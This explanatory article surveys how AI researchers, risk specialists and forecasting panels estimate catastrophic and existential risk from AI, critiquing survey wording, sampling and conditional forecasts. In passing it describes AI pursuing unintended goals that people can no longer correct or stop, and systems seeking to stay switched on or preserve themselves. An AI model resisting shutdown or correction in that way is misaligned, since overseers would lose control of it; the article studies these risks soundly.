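# Expert and public alarm about AI: who voices it, why, and how mixed signals shape public understanding

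## What counts as alarm about AI, and who counts as an expert

Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) here means any statement, made publicly or in a survey, that AI may cause serious harm, from lost jobs to human extinction. Scientists have raised such worries since the 1960s, mostly among themselves. In 2023 many of the field's best-known researchers signed two short public texts, and the most extreme worries reached newspapers and parliaments. Researchers disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's systems, think AI could endanger civilization, but Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with them for that work, considers the risk remote.

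The disagreement over expert alarm about AI is partly substantive and partly about what the words mean. "Experts fear AI" can refer to the probability experts assign to a bad outcome, how they feel, or how they rank AI against other problems. The experts may be people who build AI, study its dangers, or run a company that sells it.

### The harms, and the words for them

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 kinds of harm. A few of these dominate public debate. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance to write malware or design a biological weapon. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Many people fear job losses. Others fear a concentration of power, in which the owners of the strongest systems accumulate wealth and political control.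 Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers call this mismatch of goals misalignment.

Extinction doesn't fit well in such a list because it is an outcome, while most of the other items are ways that harm could come about. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to extinction: people could weaponize very powerful AI or lose control of it. So a respondent who answers "misuse" may be thinking of anything from scam emails to a plague.

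An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. "Catastrophic" is a much looser word. Saeri and colleagues applied it to harms that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. They note that an earlier forecasting tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Two headlines about "catastrophic risk from AI" can therefore refer to events that differ in size by a factor of hundreds.

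Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an AI system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the milestone before it, a system that roughly matches humans across those domains, though definitions of AGI vary a good deal.

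The term p(doom) began as insiders' shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In some of these estimates, collected by Axios, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%. LeCun gives no number, saying only "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

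Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions rather than disagreeing. As Axios points out, "doom" means literal extinction to some and the collapse of civilization to others. Many speakers also don't say what period they have in mind. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction before 2040 is far more alarmed than someone who gives a 10% chance of any lasting loss of control at any time.

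### Likelihood, worry and priority

Maria, an invented survey respondent, works on computer vision and publishes at major conferences. One survey team asks her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something equally permanent, and she writes 10%. Another team asks how much concern the prospect deserves, and she ticks "a little". A third asks an open-ended question about what worries her most about AI, and she writes "fake videos at election time".

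A journalist could accurately report that an AI researcher belongs to the large minority (about half, on some question wordings) who see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extinction-level outcome. The same researcher could also belong to the overwhelming majority who don't mention extinction when they can name any worry they like.

Maria is not confused. Fake videos are already here, while she may think the danger is decades away or doubt that anything she could do now would reduce it. She may also be able to defend her 10% without feeling alarmed, much as people can quote the odds of a car crash and still drive to work.

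A colleague of hers could show the reverse pattern, putting the chance of extinction at 0.1% but still ranking it at the top of the list. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of a loss by its size. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which outweighs a near-certain harm that kills a hundred thousand. Many scholars distrust this arithmetic when nobody can check the probability. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that no one can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They would rather direct attention to how companies and governments are embedding AI in society now.

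Real surveys use all of these measures, sometimes in one questionnaire. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely extinction is and, separately, how much concern various scenarios deserve. They warn that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that they cannot tell these reasons apart from their data. They also asked about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want instead of exactly what they asked for. In this large sample, as with Maria, most respondents thought the problem important and harder than other problems in AI, but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on today.

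In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. This is good evidence about what worries researchers most, but weak evidence about how likely they think extinction is, since a person with two serious fears had to leave one out. The team also had separate categories for malicious use and for alignment and control, and some people would count some of the answers in those categories as existential worries.

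Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap among risk specialists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 when specialists picked their top concerns but 20th when they rated severity. Some of that gap may come from differences in who answered, because specialists rated severity only in areas they knew but picked top concerns from the whole list.

The Brookings commentary accepts existential risk as a challenge that AI developers must eventually face, but recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. That recommendation relied on a judgement, made in July 2025, that general intelligence was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Progress since then has made the judgement about agents out of date. A reader who accepted the rest of the argument but expected such systems within two years would arrive at nearly the opposite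 priorities.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies of AI experts define "expert" differently. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted people who had written online preprints in four AI-related categories, which brought in scientists from other fields who use AI and some social scientists who study it. Saeri and colleagues required either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. People could also nominate themselves. A machine-learning professor who has never written about risk could qualify for the first sample but might well not qualify for the last, while the reverse is true of a lawyer at a think tank.

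These groups know different things. Published AI researchers know how the methods work and how fast their own subfield is advancing. Safety specialists know the arguments and experiments about how advanced systems could fail, though many chose the field because they were already worried. Staff at AI companies see models before release; executives also see the budgets and plans, and have a product to sell. Economists and other social scientists know how earlier technologies spread and how they affected workers, but usually know less about what next year's AI models will be able to do. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, are usually not AI specialists, and most of that record comes from questions that were to be settled within a few years.

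Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure some of these gaps. Of 111 respondents with machine-learning training, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This basic idea in AI safety holds that a system with almost any goal will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning tools. Respondents who knew the safety concepts least were also the least concerned.

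Worried people go and learn the arguments, so the correlation between knowing the arguments and worrying doesn't show that learning them makes people worry. The sample is also small. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to a society. To predict unemployment, an engineer who knows precisely which office tasks a new model can perform would also need to know how quickly firms will reorganize, what the law will allow, and where displaced workers will go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats forecasting AI's effects on society as a research task in its own right. It suggests methods such as studying usage data and running field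 trials that start small and widen, as drug trials do. Some structured techniques that are routine in other fields are still rare in AI risk assessment.

Grace and colleagues grant much of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, but that familiarity with the technology still puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They draw on an older finding in the sociology of technology that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. The objection seems strongest against precise probabilities of distant events. It is weaker against a researcher's warning that nobody yet knows how to make a certain kind of system reliable, because that is a claim about the researcher's own subject.

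In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI figures, into the premises behind each opinion. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people would get a second chance after a failure. The evidence comes from guests on one podcast, who may not have given all their reasoning there. If the pattern holds more widely, detailed knowledge of present systems will not settle the argument by itself.

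### From the 1960s to 2026

The modern form of the worry goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good began hopefully, claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage that writers still quote, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would make the first such machine the last invention people ever needed, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Most later fears about superintelligence expand on that condition. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist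 Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Small institutes took up the question in the 2000s and 2010s, among them Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Bostrom wrote about it in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did the physicist Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2014, Stephen Hawking joined Tegmark and Russell in publicly warning that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

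ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and brought the subject to a mass audience. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter raised four fears as questions: propaganda flooding the information channels, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and loss of control of civilization. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures.

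A signature on such a text does not show which of the four fears moved the signatory. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. They wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter, and one signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is tiny and self-selected, so it cannot show what share of all signatories felt this way, but it does show that people can sign without believing strongly in doom.

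The second text of 2023 was much shorter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, which the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not, and the trade site CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face among the first 300 or so.

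The center deliberately kept the sentence short. Its page for the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. But the short sentence expresses a priority without giving a probability, so someone who put extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%. It also doesn't rank AI above other problems, and the press release calls it crucial to address the harms that AI is already doing. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament that September, according to Bareis and colleagues.

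More letters and several resignations followed. Alarm spread further in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade.

Judging how much weight such warnings deserve requires knowing which harm the speakers meant, over how many years, and whether they were giving odds, a feeling or a ranking. It also requires knowing who was sampled and who didn't respond, whether people with the same kind of expertise have predicted AI well before, and what the speakers gain or lose by speaking up. Another question is whether hearing one famous scientist warn of extinction and another call it nonsense changes anyone's beliefs, and in which direction.

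## Surveys of AI researchers

Many of the figures people quote about AI researchers' fears come from two large surveys. Grace and colleagues, surveying researchers for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found that the median researcher sees a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), found that only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. At first sight the figures conflict, and it is easy to cite the first as proof that the field is frightened and the second as proof that it isn't.

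| | Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Invited | 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Contact | Advance notice, invitation, at least four reminders | Invitation, two reminders |
| Payment | $50 or an equivalent donation | None |
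| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question behind the headline | How probable is extinction or a similar outcome? | What one thing worries you most? |
| Headline result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

### How the two numbers arose

Grace and colleagues asked about extreme outcomes twice. First, they asked every respondent to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Near the end of the survey, they asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for both the basic question and a version that added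 "within the next 100 years". It was 10% for a version that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

That 10% is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. Every catastrophe in which people lose control of AI is also a catastrophe that AI causes, so the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups were randomly assigned and each had more than 600 people, so chance would not readily produce a gap this large between their averages (19% against 16%). The same pattern had appeared in 2022. The narrower question probably drew higher estimates because describing how a disaster could happen makes it easier to imagine.

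This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording, and the survey contains much larger ones. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

The UCL question was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. One member of the team sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, which the others helped revise into a final set of 51. Each answer could be assigned to up to three categories. No single concern dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk, at 3.4%, was not far below mainstream concerns such as bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%).

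The 3.4% also depends on where the team drew its lines. "Alignment and control" is a separate category with 4.0% of answers. So are "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The sample answer for disempowerment describes humans losing out as AI systems gain in agency and capability, which is close to what Grace and colleagues count alongside extinction. All five categories together come to 12%. That is certainly too high for existential worry, because some answers may sit in two categories and a person who worries about alignment may only have unreliable software in mind. The figure that best matches the AI Impacts definition lies somewhere between 3.4% and 12%. (Merging categories helps other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mention some kind of misuse or overuse.)

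Even at 12%, the great majority of researchers would have some other main worry. The AI Impacts data are consistent with this. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said false information such as deepfakes deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. More than half of those asked thought other people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

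The two samples also had a similar outlook. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and in the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. The typical published researcher seems to be an optimist who worries mostly about misinformation and misuse but won't rule out disaster when asked to estimate its probability, which is consistent with both headlines.

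Neither headline is about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, answers its critics and concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to permanent disempowerment. She suspects that the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. News stories that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out the half of the question about disempowerment.

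### Who answered and who didn't

Most of the people the two teams invited did not reply. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results have non-response bias. The two teams disagree about whose survey is more vulnerable to it.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The team kept only completed surveys with a "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260, or about 4%. AI Impacts compares that 4% with its own 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves out email addresses that bounced. The gap is smaller when both surveys are measured in the same way. About 16% of the people on the AI Impacts list opened the survey and about 13% finished it, while 7.6% of those invited to O'Donovan's survey started it and 5.3% finished.

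AI Impacts' response rate was still at least twice as high, most likely because it paid participants. In a pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group's response rate was so much higher that the team decided to pay everyone for the survey, which took about 15 minutes.

A response rate shows how much room there is for bias, but not whether the people who didn't respond think differently, so the invitation matters too. The AI Impacts emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, though recipients could have guessed more from the names, affiliations and link to earlier rounds. The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women and people in industry were under-represented, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. The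 UCL team acknowledges that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical, but doesn't report a similar comparison of respondents and non-respondents.

### Does the AI Impacts survey exaggerate the danger?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections soon after the results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some of them require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes does require this assumption, but the three questions about extinction and disempowerment do not, and their medians were at least as high.

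Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Van Erven complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This seems a fair criticism of the survey's rigour, but it doesn't explain the high numbers, since the median doubled in the one version that specified a mechanism.

Asking for percentages is a more serious problem. In a forecasting tournament, researchers showed one group of college graduates some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked for percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the risk was tiny would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. It adds that, as far as Grace knows, nobody has replicated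 the effect, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give higher numbers.

The reply covers people who hold a definite belief and round it badly, but not people who have no settled belief and pick a number that looks suitable on the scale in front of them. Giving half of a future sample the "1 in X" format would be an easy way to find out how many AI researchers answer this way.

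Another criticism is that worried people are more likely to respond. AI Impacts points out that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Its best reply is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those answers meant that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, so these people are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

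Respondents who couldn't remember thinking about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everybody else. This is strong evidence that safety enthusiasts don't drive the result, but it also makes the result less valuable. It suggests that the 5% depends heavily on quick reactions, and it leaves unclear what the respondents' expertise contributed. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

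The test also cannot detect sceptics who stay away on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part, but only twelve used it. Two of them included among their reasons that they disliked the likely consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. If one in six non-respondents would have answered less than 5%, and the rest would have answered like the respondents, the median for all the researchers would fall below 5%. The exact headline figure is therefore not very secure. The broader finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is much harder to overturn. Even if half of the non-respondents would have answered zero, and the rest would have answered like the respondents,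 more than a fifth of all the researchers would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation and suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, would be more likely to accept it. Citation figures suggest she was right, but seniority made little difference to how respondents rated the danger. Mitchell also noted that the six venues exclude the main AI ethics conferences. A survey that included them might well find the same probabilities but a different order of priorities, though the existing data can't show whether it would.

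Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Critics connect AI Impacts' backers with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents, as a way to reduce bias. The questions and anonymous data are public, so sceptics can redo the analysis. Funders probably have more influence over which questions get asked than over the answers. The UCL team also has a point of view, and presents its 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks.

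Surveys by other teams are a better check than arguments about motives, and Grace and colleagues list several. In 2019, another team asked 524 machine-learning researchers about the same five outcomes, and the median probability they gave to "extremely bad" was 2%. Of 327 computational linguistics researchers surveyed in 2022, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023, 17% were pessimistic about where AI will end up and 72% were optimistic. These results vary widely, and 2% is well below 5%. But in the two surveys that asked about catastrophe, a large part of the field did not dismiss it.

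### Do people worry because they know more?

Field surveyed 111 experts and found that they had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. Their opinions formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people will always be able to switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

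The clusters are patterns of correlation, and many people don't fit neatly into either. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but the overlap shows that agreeing researchers "should be concerned" commits a person to little.

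Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

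The evidence for that reading is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the concepts and worry a great deal, could alone produce much of a correlation that small. People who already expect powerful AI may also both worry about it and read about safety, in which case neither would cause the other.

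Field's survey also included a small experiment that bears on cause and effect. Each participant rated nine statements, read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. One text summarized Stuart Russell's case for worrying about alignment, and another, for comparison, was a news article that didn't discuss existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they only heard the arguments, because participants read for just a few minutes and only 87 got past that stage.

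The AI Impacts survey found the same association in a much larger sample. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. As Grace and colleagues caution, people who were already worried may have thought about the question more. Surveying the same researchers before and after a course on AI safety would be more informative than another one-off survey.

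A February 2026 poll shows how much the choice of respondents can affect an estimate. The organizers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, five times the figure for AI researchers. Part of the difference may come from the question, which covered every cause and not just AI. But even the lowest answer in the published group was 5%, the same as the median for researchers. People who put the danger at 0.1% seldom make a career of preventing it and would rarely be invited to such a meeting. The attendees know the arguments unusually well, which makes their estimates useful, but their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are right.

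### Are those closest to AI less certain about it?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the people behind nuclear missile guidance, described a "certainty trough". The people who make a technology know its weak points and are unsure about it. People who rely on it or promote it without seeing how it is made are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind it are also uncertain. O'Donovan and colleagues expected a similar pattern in AI. They found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, and conclude that this supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment".

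The survey found a wide variety of worries, but that can't really show that individual respondents were uncertain, since people can disagree with one another and each be completely confident. The team also didn't survey groups such as executives, investors or officials.

Other evidence better supports the first part of the claim, that researchers are unsure. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and almost half of the optimists put at least 5% on the extremely bad ones. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found something similar when they grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they perceived risks and benefits. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists (41%) was ambivalent, expecting both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.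 Another 21% of the scientists were positive, compared with 4% of the public, and 10% were sceptical, compared with 25% of the public.

MacKenzie's trough predicts uncertainty at both ends, so comparing scientists with the public doesn't test it either. The comparison does suggest that scientists differ from other people mostly in how much good they expect. The UCL data also suggest this. Researchers and the British public picked the same top three harms (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), but under 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers were sampled globally and the public only in Britain, so the exact gap means little.

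Some evidence goes against MacKenzie's claim. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence. AAAI members are close to the technology, yet most leaned firmly one way on this question. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. That finding supports MacKenzie if company researchers count as closer to the technology than professors, but not if they are just closer to their employers' commercial interests.

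A proper test would compare the range of answers each person considers possible. The AI Impacts survey already asks each researcher for three dates or three probabilities for a milestone, and the spread between them measures that person's uncertainty. Executives, investors and journalists would need to answer the same questions. If MacKenzie is right, their ranges should be narrower than the researchers'. That would be a reason to give less weight to confident views from people one step removed from the work, including the view that nothing will go wrong.

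### What researchers think now

The large surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023 and the UCL respondents in June and July 2024, although the UCL paper came out in March 2026. The AI Impacts respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved some of the most famous ones.

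AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts still listed them as coming soon at the end of October 2025. The February 2026 summit poll is recent enough, but it doesn't represent the field as a whole.

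The earlier survey rounds give little evidence that researchers became more alarmed as the technology improved. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years closer. Yet the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Support for safety research did grow, with the share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rising from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

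## Forecasting panels and their track record

Forecasting panels collect predictions and later compare them with what happened. By contrast, AI researchers who answer "5%" in a fifteen-minute survey seldom find out how good their answer was. Panel organizers set a date for each outcome and define it precisely enough that a stranger could later say whether it happened. They also ask for written reasons, regularly pose new questions, and sometimes repeat an old one to see who has changed their mind.

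A single forecast rarely reveals how skilled a forecaster is. Someone who gave 20% to an event that then happened may have judged the odds well. But a forecaster who gives low odds to many events that happen will score worse than one who gives them higher odds, so skill can be judged over dozens of questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

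The first three waves showed no split between staff at AI companies, who have a reputation for expecting fast progress, and economists, who have a reputation for doubting it. Of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Within each group, though, people disagreed a great deal. One question asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

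The panel turned to major harms in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question was how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A plane crash can kill 50 people, so a bad accident or attack could meet this threshold without coming close to threatening humanity.

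Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 16% chance by that date. The risk specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were much more pessimistic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their answers as at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in each of 18 areas of risk, and any catastrophe they defined is large enough to count as a LEAP harm event. Both groups could be right only if those 18 kinds of catastrophe nearly always happened together. Saeri's specialists work on AI risk, which may explain part of the gap. Considering dangers one at a time also tends to raise the total, because each danger gets its own description and number.

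### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

The gravest outcome the institute asked about was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists gave one answer assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

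| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts, estimates of how likely one thing is if another happens. To get an overall estimate for the century, a forecaster has to weight the 2% and 10% figures by the odds of slow and rapid progress. A hypothetical forecaster who accepts both figures and thinks progress will be either slow (75%) or rapid (25%) would put the overall risk at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. If a year of surprising results led the forecaster to reverse those odds, the overall risk would rise to 8%, even though their view of how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability had not changed. Two people can therefore give very different values of p(doom) while disagreeing only about how fast AI will progress.

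The rise from 2% to 10% does not isolate the effect of speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that people usually want to know what a condition would cause, but a conditional forecast covers everything that would come along with it. A world with rapid progress may also be one in which governments failed to regulate AI or raced each other to build it, and some of the extra risk would come from that. Panelists also gave a causal reason, with optimists and pessimists agreeing that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

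The institute's first report on LEAP described these weights wrongly. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explains it in full. An expert could answer "23%" while being certain that most panelists will choose the moderate scenario, and so give the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win.

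The report had also left out the words "best match", which weaken the claim, because reality can be closest to the rapid scenario without fulfilling it. The institute accepted both criticisms and in November 2025 changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is accurate, but a predicted vote share can't be used as a weight in the calculation above.

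### Less progress, fewer disasters, more worry

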